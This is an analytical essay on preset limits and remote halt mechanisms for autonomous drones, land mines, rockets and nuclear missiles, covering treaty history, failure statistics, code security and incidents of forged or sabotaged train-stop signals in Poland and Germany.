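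The owner can't use the clock to stop a drone on demand, though, and shorter limits require more drones. Suppose the base is fifteen minutes' flight from the border. A drone with a four-hour clock spends three and a half hours on patrol, so if the commander loses contact and then wants a halt, the drone will carry on for another hour and three-quarters on average. A one-hour clock cuts that to fifteen minutes, but each drone would then spend half of every flight travelling. Keeping forty drones over the border would take eighty in rotation instead of about forty-six.

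Fuel limits how long an aircraft can fly even if nobody programs a limit, but a mine can stay active for decades. The oldest legal rules requiring such limits are about mines.

### Drifting mines and spent torpedoes

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking Chinese boats after the war ended. At the Hague conference of 1907, China's delegate said the mines had killed hundreds of people.

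The conference's eighth convention forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target. In the terms used for drones, the unanchored mine has a one-hour timer, the anchored mine has a geographical limit, and the torpedo is allowed one attack.

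The convention had large gaps. For anchored mines that stayed in place, governments promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. A country without suitable mines had to convert its stock as soon as possible, with no deadline. The rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. A later study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the rules have never strictly applied in any war since and effectively exclude modern mines that detonate without contact. It nevertheless concludes that they influenced customary law, which can bind states that never signed.

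### Land mines that switch themselves off

*Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, sets numerical standards for land mines in its technical annex and requires strict compliance with them. States adopted the protocol in May 1996, and it took effect in December 1998. It has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

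The annex covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than one in ten activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inert, usually a battery that powers the mine and eventually runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. If self-destruction fails 10 percent of the time, the backup can fail in no more than one in 100 of the remaining mines.

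The same standards apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless the army fences and monitors the minefield. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

A flat battery is an attractive backup because it doesn't depend on anything happening at the right moment. An army could apply the same idea to a drone by giving it a warhead that can't detonate without power. Otherwise, a drone that ran out of fuel could crash with a live warhead. The protocol addresses a similar problem by banning anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone disturbs it, if they can keep working after the mine has stopped working.

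### How often the mechanisms fail

Self-destructing mines have failed more often in the field than official figures suggested. A 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined American mines in the 1991 Gulf War. US forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate of one in 10,000, about twelve should have been duds, but a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait found well over a thousand.

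Some of those mines may never have armed, and their batteries should have run down within months, so the count does not show how many were still dangerous. But people clearing a field have to treat every mine as live.

In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern estimated that about 10 percent of the self-destructing bomblets of one Israeli-designed type used in Lebanon in 2006 had failed to explode. Tests had suggested a failure rate of about 1 percent. The self-destruct device depended on the fuze arming properly, so one fault could disable both the fuze and the device. A drone's time limit would have the same weakness if its clock ran on the targeting computer.

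If each drone's limit had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, there would be a 98.5 percent chance that at least one of the forty drones would continue past its limit. A drone is easier to test than a mine because its owner can fly it many times before arming it. But the bomblets had also passed their tests, so good test results would not guarantee that the drones' limits work in use.

### Rockets that end their own flights

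Rocket companies have the most experience enforcing preset limits on a fast-moving vehicle. An autonomous flight termination system uses onboard equipment instead of a safety officer to decide whether to end the flight.

Before launch, engineers load the limits, such as lines on a map the rocket must not cross and points it must have passed by a certain time. Two units on the rocket repeatedly work out its position and speed, mainly from satellite and inertial navigation (which tracks movement with onboard sensors), and estimate where the wreckage would fall. If the rocket breaks a limit, either unit can typically end the flight. If the units lose reliable position data, they allow the flight to continue only as long as the rocket could not have reached anywhere it might hurt people.

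Setting limits before launch lets an autonomous system apply them, which removes some false halts. In May 2017 safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after about four minutes because they had stopped receiving reliable data. The rocket was on course, and the company traced the problem to a contractor's wrongly configured ground equipment, which an autonomous system would not have needed.

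Setting limits before launch can also prevent a missed halt. On 16 January 2025, SpaceX lost contact with a Starship that was still within its limits. The vehicle broke up about three minutes later, and SpaceX concluded that the onboard system had triggered automatically. A radio order might not have reached it. On an earlier flight, in April 2023, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after the system set off its charges, so even when the system triggers correctly, its mechanism must be strong enough to complete the halt.

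When limits are fixed before launch, the owner loses the chance to overrule a bad one. In March 2024 the Japanese company Space One launched its first Kairos rocket, which destroyed itself after about five seconds. Space One found no fault in the rocket's equipment, but it found that the engine had produced slightly less thrust than predicted, which took the rocket outside limits based on that prediction. Five seconds would have given a safety officer little time to judge the matter, but over a four-hour patrol a commander may well learn something that the people who set the limits did not know.

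### Stepping down in stages

Preset rules can also restrict a drone in stages when it loses contact. It could first stop taking new targets, then lock its weapons while still moving and protecting itself, and later withdraw. The times below are an example for the border patrol.

| Time since last valid message | What each drone does | What the enemy gains by jamming this long |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | Patrols and attacks as usual | Nothing |
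| 10 seconds to 1 minute | Finishes attacks in progress but starts none | Vehicles can start to cross |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Locks its weapons, keeps filming and avoids fire | Vehicles can cross on camera |
| More than 10 minutes | Flies home on a stored route | Nobody watches the border |

A separate clock would send every drone home four hours after launch, with or without contact.

If the commander loses contact just as refugees reach the road, the forty drones can still do some harm. If each drone makes one attack an hour and each attack takes 36 seconds, an average of 0.4 attacks will be in progress when the link fails, and the drones will start another 0.1 in the next ten seconds. On average, about half an attack therefore takes place after the commander loses control. If the drones carried on until their clocks ran out, they would make about seventy attacks.

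The earliest restriction gives the enemy most of what it wants. Its vehicles need five minutes to cross, so it only has to jam for five minutes and ten seconds, as it would against a simple ten-second timer. The later stages have more effect on what the owner keeps, because until the drones turn for home, they are still over the valley and can fight again seconds after the jamming stops.

The owner loses more time when drones withdraw. Suppose the jammer reaches 20 km and the drones fly at 100 km/h. They turn back after ten minutes and leave the jammed area twelve minutes later, when they can receive orders again. If the jamming stops then, they need another twelve minutes to return, so the enemy gains twelve minutes beyond the time it spent jamming. But the commander can again halt drones that would otherwise have stayed out of reach.

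An owner could lengthen the early stages during an assault. If the drones kept taking new targets for thirty minutes, the enemy would have to jam for thirty-five to cross safely, but a missed halt would lead to about twenty attacks. Limiting each drone to one attack without contact would cap the total at forty. The enemy could then send cheap decoys to use up those attacks.

"Self-protection" also needs a definition. A drone can dodge a missile with its weapons locked, but it can't shoot at whoever launched it. A drone allowed to return fire while out of contact could attack border guards on its own side who fired at it out of fear.

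### What the Red Cross proposes

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed to attack people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example by keeping them away from civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, so it treats preset limits as an addition to a halt channel.

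In August 2026, the ICRC followed this up with a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC 2026). The 2021 position sets no maximum duration or area. That is understandable, since four hours over an empty sea may be safer than ten minutes over a market, but it leaves a lot to the commander who sets the limits.

### What the UN talks agreed

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years in a group of government experts under the same convention as the mine protocol. In its 2023 report, the group said states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

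The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, lists measures by which states should keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control, including limits on duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously. Under the draft, a weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A drone that extended its own patrol because a convoy was approaching would go against this.

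The draft also said states should ensure that the weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", an army could satisfy this clause with only a timer or only a halt channel. The clause set no time limit or failure rate, whereas the mine protocol has both.

This wording was provisional. On 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished, the chair presented a revised text and set aside that evening for informal talks on the paragraphs about human control, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted that the chair had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing.

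EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted its report on 4 September. On that last day, the chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if it picks its own targets from a general class, as distinct from one used against a particular formation chosen by the attackers. The border drones would count as autonomous, as they do under the US directive.

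According to the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised. It did not understand the text to require constant direct human control. On that reading, a drone could keep flying and protecting itself through the later stages of a step-down.

The report creates no binding rules. It recommends that a review conference in November endorse its conclusions and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In September, Austria said the conclusions should become the basis for treaty negotiations, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control (both in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Human Rights Watch called the text a sufficient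 foundation for negotiations but thought it understated the group's progress (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to start treaty negotiations because the United States and Russia were opposed. At the end of November 2026, no treaty set a time limit for drones like the one the mine protocol sets for scattered mines. Some national rules set partial limits, such as the US directive's requirement that attacks stay within an intended time and area.

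### False clocks and false positions

Preset limits protect against jamming only if the drone can tell without outside help when it has reached them. This is easy for a time limit, since an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 0.3 seconds in four hours. An enemy can't alter the clock by radio unless the designers let the drone correct it from satellite signals, which a four-hour limit doesn't require.

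Limits on position are much harder to enforce reliably. In a June 2012 demonstration in New Mexico, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used counterfeit satellite navigation signals to make a hovering drone descend. An enemy might use the same method to make a border drone lock its weapons inside its permitted area or attack vehicles outside it.

Designers can check satellite positions against inertial navigation or pictures of the ground. But inertial navigation drifts. A good aircraft system may be off by about 2 km after an hour and 7 km after four, and the cheap sensors in small drones drift far more. Pictures are less useful at night or over snow.

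A drone could lock its weapons whenever it could not confirm that it was inside its area, but the enemy could then cause a false halt by jamming satellite navigation instead of the command link. If the drone kept attacking using its estimated position, the same jamming could send it over a town. A geographical limit therefore brings back the dilemma of the jammed channel, which a clock or an attack counter avoids. An owner who relies on a geographical limit would do well to add a short clock, since a drone flying at 100 km/h can't stray more than about 17 km in ten minutes.

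### Truces and surprises

The main objection to preset limits is that they can't respond to events. Diplomats can work around this by delaying the start of a truce until the drones' time limits expire. An owner that sees talks going well could shorten that delay by switching to one-hour limits beforehand, though it would then need more drones in rotation.

Refugees can arrive and software can fail without warning. In those cases, a supporter of preset limits can say only that the harm will end at a known time, which may be little comfort to the refugees. Preset limits work much better alongside a halt channel. The owner could let messages shorten the drones' limits but never extend them. A commander could then stop the drones early for a truce, and an enemy with stolen keys could not make them fight longer than the owner allowed at launch.

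The owner would have to accept the same restriction. Even in a desperate battle, a drone would break off at the four-hour mark, whether or not it still had fuel, targets and a perfect link to its commander. An enemy with stolen keys could still send the patrol home.

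## Can a halt order be kept from the enemy? The dispute over destroying one's own nuclear missiles in flight

Losing a drone patrol to stolen keys would be a setback, but an enemy that could stop a country's nuclear missiles in the same way could attack without fearing retaliation. The United States has chosen not to run this risk. It can destroy a missile in flight during a test, but not one launched with a nuclear warhead, even if the launch was a mistake. Physicists have written about adding this ability to nuclear-armed missiles since at least 1979, and a retired general took up the idea in 2024.

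### Why operational missiles carry no destruct charge

A nuclear missile could be launched wrongly in several ways. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) distinguishes accidental launches, caused by a fault such as a computer glitch, from unauthorised launches, which somebody carries out without the president's order. In a mistaken launch, the president gives the order in response to a false warning. At the time, the United States and Russia each kept roughly 900 missile-borne warheads ready for launch within minutes. The United States could not recall or re-aim its missiles after launch.

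The Air Force had more control over its bombers, which turned back unless their crews received a go-code. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reports that the code reached 95 percent of the aircraft in early tests. At that rate, about one crew in twenty would have turned back in a real war. The National Security Archive notes that the Air Force had no such "positive control" over its long-range missiles.

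General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, gave the best-known reason for leaving nuclear missiles with no way to recall or destroy them in flight. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, quote it from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. In their reading, Power warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential", because enemy agents who understood it could turn the weapon into a dud. Schlosser adds that the command refused to put the destruct charges used in flight tests on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to set them all off in midflight.

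A broken part would disable one missile and leave hundreds of others to deter an attack, but a stolen set of codes, or a flaw common to every receiver, could disarm the whole force within minutes. Deterrence could have failed even if every missile worked, because Soviet leaders might have attacked if they wrongly believed they had the codes to destroy the American missiles.

### The duty to try

The United States has nevertheless promised to try to stop any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accident from causing damage. Article 2 of the agreement on nuclear accidents that it signed with the Soviet Union on 30 September 1971 requires the country whose weapon is involved to make every effort "to render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". The physicist Sherman Frankel cites this agreement in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through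 Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the most detailed public proposal for a destruct system.

Frankel thought it remarkable that the United States had signed a treaty with this clause and then built nothing that could carry it out on a missile in flight. Many American arms control negotiators had forgotten the clause or paid it little attention, and the government's summary of the treaty left it out.

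The clause doesn't settle the dispute, though, because it requires only an effort. A government without destruct charges could say it had done all it could by warning the other side. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, described the obligation as making "every feasible effort", which leaves open whether a country has to build the means in advance.

Frankel found no official study of the question after searching the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asking former senior officials. The RAND Corporation later examined the idea with money from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003). Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, lists destruct mechanisms among RAND's ten options for making accidental nuclear war less likely. RAND's plan called for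 consultations first and deployment within five to seven years. Two decades later, the United States still had no such system, according to Allen and Levin.

At the 2003 seminar that Carnegie describes, Mosher found a different option particularly compelling. Each country would put sensors around the other's missile silos, so its leaders could check whether a warning of attack was real. Power's objection doesn't apply to sensors, because they give an enemy no way to stop a missile, but they also can't bring down a missile that has already been launched.

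### Frankel's destruct system

In Frankel's design, radars, sensors near the silos and early-warning satellites would detect a launch and alert a control centre. Somebody with the authority to launch nuclear weapons would decide whether to destroy the missile. The centre would then send the missile's destruct code by satellite, and the government would tell the target country what was happening.

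Frankel also set rules for who could destroy missiles in flight. At any level of command too junior to decide on a launch, different people would have to handle launching missiles and destroying them. If the authority to launch passed to lower commanders in a crisis, the authority to destroy would pass with it.

The signal needs little power. Frankel assumed 50 different 32-bit codes, each repeated six times with long pauses in between. Sending them all within ten minutes requires 160 bits per second. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit could transmit at that rate to a missile anywhere on its side of the earth with about 12 watts, including a tenfold allowance for losses.

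Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest way to make it harmless. Frankel rejected relying on this alone because the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. Radar could detect the explosion of a conventional charge, but a dishonest owner might stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. Frankel thought the surest proof of destruction was to set off the warhead itself in space at very low yield, so that satellites could detect the X-rays.

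Destroying a missile in flight can prevent a war only if the target's leaders soon learn that it has been destroyed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that an American president would have at most 12 minutes to decide on a response. If leaders elsewhere have about as much time, destroying the missile in the twentieth minute may be too late to prevent a nuclear war.

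### Guessing the code or stealing it

A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Frankel's receiver would accept only a few tries, so an enemy's chance of guessing correctly is the number of tries divided by the number of values. For 100 tries it is

100 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.000000023,

or about 2 in 100 million. If the enemy made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles, its chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 43,000.

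A limit on tries has a drawback that Frankel doesn't discuss. Someone who wanted a stray missile to reach its target could send 100 wrong codes and use up the tries before the real order arrived. Even without a limit, the slow data rate offers some protection. At 160 bits per second, a receiver can take in only 3,000 codes in ten minutes, which gives a guesser less than one chance in a million. A longer code would reduce the odds as much as the owner wanted.

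To limit the damage from spying, the missile would regularly replace its code with a new random number. It would have to send the new code to the control centre, and an enemy might intercept the message. Frankel proposed combining the code with a second random number, stored only at the missile field and the centre. As long as nobody uses the second number twice, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the code.

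Stealing a code from the people who hold it is much easier than guessing it. Frankel proposed keeping the codes for different missiles at different sites, so that a single theft could not disarm the whole force. The owner could also split each code into parts, only some of which would be needed to reconstruct it. The table compares ways of storing one code. In this illustration, a spy has a 1 percent chance of stealing whatever a given site holds, the owner has a 10 percent chance of being unable to reach that site when the code is needed, and the sites are independent.

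| How the owner stores the code | Enemy can send it | Owner cannot send it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code at one site | 1% | 10% |
| Whole code at each of five sites | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Five parts, all needed | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |
| Five parts, any three enough | 0.001% | 0.9% |

With the last arrangement, theft and loss are both much less likely than if the owner keeps the code at one site. Splitting a code can reduce both missed and false halts, whereas changing what a jammed drone does by default only trades missed halts for false ones. The advantage depends on the sites being independent, because an engineer who helped to build all five, or a flaw in software they share, could give the enemy every part of the code at once.

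According to Frankel, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, explained why even a small risk might be unacceptable: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

### The code that switches the halt off

Frankel's answer was a second code, the "disable code", which would turn off the destruct function. The function would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to wage nuclear war, a control centre could send the disable code. The missiles would then no longer respond to the destruct code, whoever sent it, and nobody could turn the function back on by radio.

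This largely meets Power's objection, but it is a major concession, because the missile can be stopped in peacetime or a crisis but not in war. Frankel could not guarantee that the enemy would never obtain the destruct code, so the design makes the code useless when the enemy would most want to use it.

This may be a good trade-off for nuclear missiles. An accidental or unauthorised launch does the most harm in peacetime, because it could start a war. A president who has made an irrevocable decision to launch also has no further use for a halt order. But a president could make that decision on bad information and learn ten minutes later that there had been no attack.

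The timing of the disable code also matters. If the owner sends it before launch, over the missile field's own cables, any destruct code the enemy has becomes useless before the missile leaves the ground. If the owner waits until the missile is in flight, an enemy with the destruct code can try to use it first, and can jam the disable code to gain time.

The disable code also needs protection from the side that owns it. An officer who launched a missile without authority could use the code to keep anyone from stopping it. Frankel therefore suggested keeping disable codes high in the chain of command, even after launch codes had passed to lower commanders.

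A disable code would suit the forty border drones much less well. Their commander is most likely to need a halt during the fighting, so disabling the halt function when the fighting starts would remove most of its value. The commander might still disable it for a single assault, since each drone's four-hour clock would limit the damage. A clock would not help on a missile, because the missile needs only half an hour to reach a city.

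### What a jammer could do

Frankel's paper covers guessing, interception and spying, but not jamming. A missile whose halt signal is jammed flies on to its target, so jamming can block a real halt order but cannot trigger a false one.

Frankel's signal would be easy to jam. A jammer 2,000 km from the missile would be about twenty times closer than the satellite, so with the same power and antennas its signal would arrive roughly 400 times stronger. Spread-spectrum radio could offset much of this advantage, and a satellite in a lower orbit would help. But whether anyone would want to jam the signal depends on how the launch came about.

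| Why the missile is in the air | What its owner wants | What the target country wants | Who gains by jamming the destruct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident | To destroy it | To see it destroyed | Neither country |
| A launch by a rogue crew | To destroy it | To see it destroyed | The crew |
| A false warning, after the owner finds the error | To destroy it | To see it destroyed | Neither country |
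| A deliberate attack | To hit the target | To see it destroyed | Neither country |

The target country never gains by blocking an order to destroy the missiles heading toward it. On the border, an enemy that jams drones to protect its vehicles may block a halt order by accident. American long-range missiles navigate mainly with their own internal instruments, so a target country has much less reason to jam them. A rogue crew or a third party that wants a war might still try to block the order. Both are serious possibilities, but neither is likely to have jammers as powerful as a major state's.

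The target country could help destroy a stray missile. Since each missile has its own random code, the owner could send that missile's code over the hotline and ask the other government to transmit it as well. Frankel didn't propose this, but did suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union share the relay satellites.

Making the missile destroy itself when it loses contact would solve the jamming problem for accidental launches, but it would be disastrous for deterrence. An enemy could then defeat retaliation by jamming the signal or destroying the transmitters in its first strike.

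### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is a policy of firing a country's missiles before the enemy's missiles land. Supporters think it discourages a surprise attack on missile silos, while opponents fear that a false alarm would start a war. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officers at American warning centres have three or four minutes to judge whether an alarm is genuine. In two false alarms, officers reportedly took eight minutes, and their superiors relieved them of duty.

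Frankel argued that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes, while their missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real. An enemy would then have more reason to believe that the leaders would launch on warning, and so would be less likely to attack.

The extra time would be much less useful if the president had launched the whole force. Suppose that each destruct order works 999 times in 1,000, the reliability that test ranges require of their own systems, and that failures are independent. A single missile launched by mistake would have a 0.1 percent chance of reaching its target. With 100 missiles, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.5 percent, and with 400 it is 33 percent. If being able to cancel made leaders three times as likely to launch all 400 on a false warning, the risk of at least one nuclear explosion would be about as high as without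 the destruct system, though far fewer missiles would arrive.

Frankel recognised that a president might use the system to "play chicken", launching missiles to frighten an opponent and planning to destroy them in time. He dismissed this as unrealistic, given how leaders had behaved over the previous 40 years, although none of those leaders had missiles they could destroy in flight.

US officials sometimes saw an advantage in seeming reckless. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) describes a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous". Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the Soviet Union guessing about whether the United States would do it, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought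 it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". Nobody in that account proposed launching missiles as a bluff, but a launch that seemed reversible might have tempted officials who reasoned this way.

Launch on warning also weakens Frankel's protection against spies. The owner has to leave the destruct function on while checking whether the attack is real. If it is real and the attacker has stolen the codes, the attacker can destroy the missiles before the owner sends the disable code. Power's objection would then apply in full to any missiles launched on warning.

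### The submarine commanders

In 1990 the United States had electronic locks on many of its nuclear weapons, but not on the thousands aboard navy ships. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they strongly opposed such locks and were also "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct systems, mainly because extra parts might make a missile less reliable. If they had to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct system, which would not prevent a captain from firing. Frankel doesn't say how many commanders gave these views.

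They worried mainly about faults, not spies. Test ranges already have strict rules to prevent unwanted destruct orders, but a test flight lasts only minutes. A receiver and destruct charge on a submarine missile would have to remain safe for years at sea, beside a nuclear warhead.

### A halt order for the Sentinel missile

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the idea in 2024. The United States plans to replace its 400 or so Minuteman III missiles through a programme called Sentinel, at an estimated cost of $140 billion, and they want the new missiles to include a way to disarm warheads after launch. They think two generations of officials have "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can protect a missile's hardware and software from an enemy.

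Their link would run only one way, from the president to the missile. The order could reach a land-based missile for most of its roughly 30-minute flight.

| Phase of flight | Approximate length | Can the order get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burning | 5 minutes | Yes, from land, sea or satellite |
| Coasting through space | 20 to 25 minutes | Yes, from the ground or satellite |
| Re-entering the atmosphere | Most of the last minute | No, because hot plasma around the warhead blocks radio |
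| Final descent | A few seconds | Probably only from satellite |

A missile from a submarine could arrive in about half the time, which would shorten the coasting phase.

Allen and Levin say that 50 bits per second, the rate of a satellite navigation signal, would be more than enough. At that rate a 32-bit code takes 0.64 seconds to send, so it could arrive even during the final descent, though with little time for repeats. Sending separate codes to 400 missiles over one such channel would take more than four minutes. There is easily enough time for that while the missiles are coasting, but not during the final descent.

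The order could make the rocket destroy itself during its ascent, send the missile into outer space, or disarm the warhead before or after re-entry. Disarming the warhead would save the people at the target, but Frankel's objection still applies. The target's leaders could not tell a disarmed warhead from a live one, and might retaliate before it landed.

The owner would set the codes just before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design would still lack the key. This is a good defence against forged orders, though not against stolen keys, and cryptography has improved much since Power's time. Allen and Levin also say modern receivers can reject interference, but they don't analyse what a determined jammer could do.

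Unlike Frankel, Allen and Levin don't propose a disable code. They want the president to be able to stop a missile after an accident or a "reconciliation" with the enemy, but Frankel's code would make it impossible to stop one for a reconciliation once war had begun. Their design would keep the halt order available in wartime, but the owner would have to accept the risk of theft that Frankel's code was meant to remove.

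### Whether anyone can trust the electronics

Allen and Levin acknowledge that their proposal depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics. They point to the secure facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that makes most of the American-made microelectronics for nuclear weapons, and to newer ways of protecting chips.

Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM*, gives reasons for doubt. Commercial components are likely to become more common as the United States modernises its nuclear forces. Manufacturers often design, make and assemble them in different countries, and a hidden feature is almost impossible to find once built in. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that two programmes that help detect missile launches or carry nuclear orders had not followed some procedures for preventing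 such sabotage.

The rest of a destruct system could fail without any sabotage. In 2015 tests of one of those programmes, a family of satellite terminals, nuclear emergency messages sometimes failed to arrive or arrived corrupted. The other, a set of early-warning satellites, detects about 8,000 bursts of heat a year, only about 200 of them from missile launches. A control centre would need better evidence than a burst of heat before it destroyed a missile, which is a good reason to add Frankel's sensors at the silos.

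Borja also describes a failure in October 2010, when control centres at a Wyoming base lost contact with all fifty of their missiles for a little under an hour. A badly seated circuit card in one centre had jammed their shared channel. The centres normally send a constant signal that stops the missiles from obeying launch commands from a special aircraft, but they couldn't send it while the channel was down. If somebody had imitated the aircraft's command, the crews on the ground could not have blocked it. Investigators had traced a similar fault to another loose card in 1998, but the Air Force never carried out some of their recommendations.

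These weaknesses count against adding a destruct receiver, since every new input gives an attacker something else to try. But a hidden feature in a guidance computer could disable a missile that has no destruct receiver. Power's "fail-disable potential" may therefore exist already, and the important question is how much a destruct receiver would add to it. The Air Force could answer that most cheaply while engineers are still designing the missile because, as Borja notes, mistakes cost more to correct the later they are found.

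## Do attackers exploit systems that stop by default, and are stopped machines safe?

People who want weapons to keep operating after losing contact predict that an enemy will exploit a rule that makes them stop. Those who want weapons to stop reply that a stopped machine does little harm. American nuclear missiles have no destruct receivers for an enemy to attack, but people have attacked civilian railways and a refinery that stop when something seems wrong, and those attacks help to test the prediction. Several American military accidents help to test the reply.

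### Forged stop signals in Poland

Polish trains have a "radio-stop" function that applies the emergency brake when a train's radio picks up a certain signal. Railway staff who see danger can use it to stop every train nearby. In 2023 the signal carried no proof of who had sent it.

On the night of 25–26 August 2023, somebody sent a false stop signal near the Polish city of Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More false signals followed in other regions. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) puts the weekend's total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 passenger trains in four regions. The operator said passengers had been in no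 danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

Polish railways are the main route for Western military aid to Ukraine, as The Sun Daily's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* (2023) notes, and some railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios. Russian sabotage was therefore an obvious suspicion, but police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. They accused the men of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning, but not of causing the stops near Szczecin or those on the Tuesday. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) adds that a leading cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a "prank".

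Radio Gdańsk reports that some analysts objected to calling this a cyberattack because the culprits had only broadcast the railway's own stop signal. That makes it a clear case of forging. It also supports the prediction that people will exploit an easy way to stop someone else's machines. One signal near Szczecin caused up to about 50 hours of train delays (20 trains for two and a half hours), and the senders may have done it only for amusement.

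The trains were vulnerable because they could not check the stop orders they received, not because they stopped by default. An authenticated signal, like the one American test ranges developed after a stray order destroyed a Global Hawk in 1999, would have blocked these forgeries without changing the default. It would also have made the alarm harder to raise, since everyone who might need to stop a train quickly would need a radio with the right key.

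### Cut cables in Germany

On the morning of 8 October 2022, all trains in northern Germany stopped for about three hours. Somebody had deliberately cut communications cables in two places, according to Michigan Public's *An act of sabotage shut down parts of Germany's rail system* (2022). The cuts disabled the digital radio system that the operator, Deutsche Bahn, uses to communicate with its trains, and the company halted traffic.

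This is the closest civilian parallel to a drone that stops when it receives no signal. The saboteurs disabled the link, as a jammer would, and the railway's own rules stopped the trains without anyone forging an order.

In the October 2022 attack on the German railway, saboteurs cut two cables, one in Berlin and the other more than 400 km away in Herne. The cables were supposed to back each other up, according to *October 2022 German railway attack* on Kris Yotam's wiki. If each cable failed on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Someone who knew which two cables mattered could make both fail in a morning. DW reports that a Green member of parliament said the attack required "very precise knowledge of the railway's radio system". An enemy planning to cut off a drone patrol with several communication links would look for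 the same kind of knowledge.

Deutsche Bahn at first announced a "technical fault", and ministers spoke of a deliberate act only later. ThaiCERT's *GSM-R Railway Communication System Outage Across Germany Causes Widespread Train Service Suspension* describes a later railway radio outage that also stopped trains widely, but with no evidence of a cyberattack or cut cables. A drone could in principle stop for a broken radio and carry on through jamming, but it would have seconds to tell a fault from an attack, which took Deutsche Bahn's engineers hours with the whole network to inspect.

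### A warning about American train brakes

Many American trains have a device on the last wagon that exchanges messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that weak authentication could let an attacker within radio range send the device false brake commands. These could either stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

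The messages do carry a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message so that the receiver can detect errors. Radio noise is very unlikely to produce a matching number by chance, but a forger can calculate the right number for a false message as easily as the railway can for a real one.

CISA knew of no attack that had exploited this weakness when it last revised the advisory, in September 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. The railways' trade association is working on replacement equipment.

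Twenty years without a known attack is some evidence that attackers leave many weaknesses alone. It is weak evidence about war, because few people gain anything by stopping an American freight train in peacetime, while an enemy with vehicles waiting at a border has a much better reason to exploit a system that stops by default.

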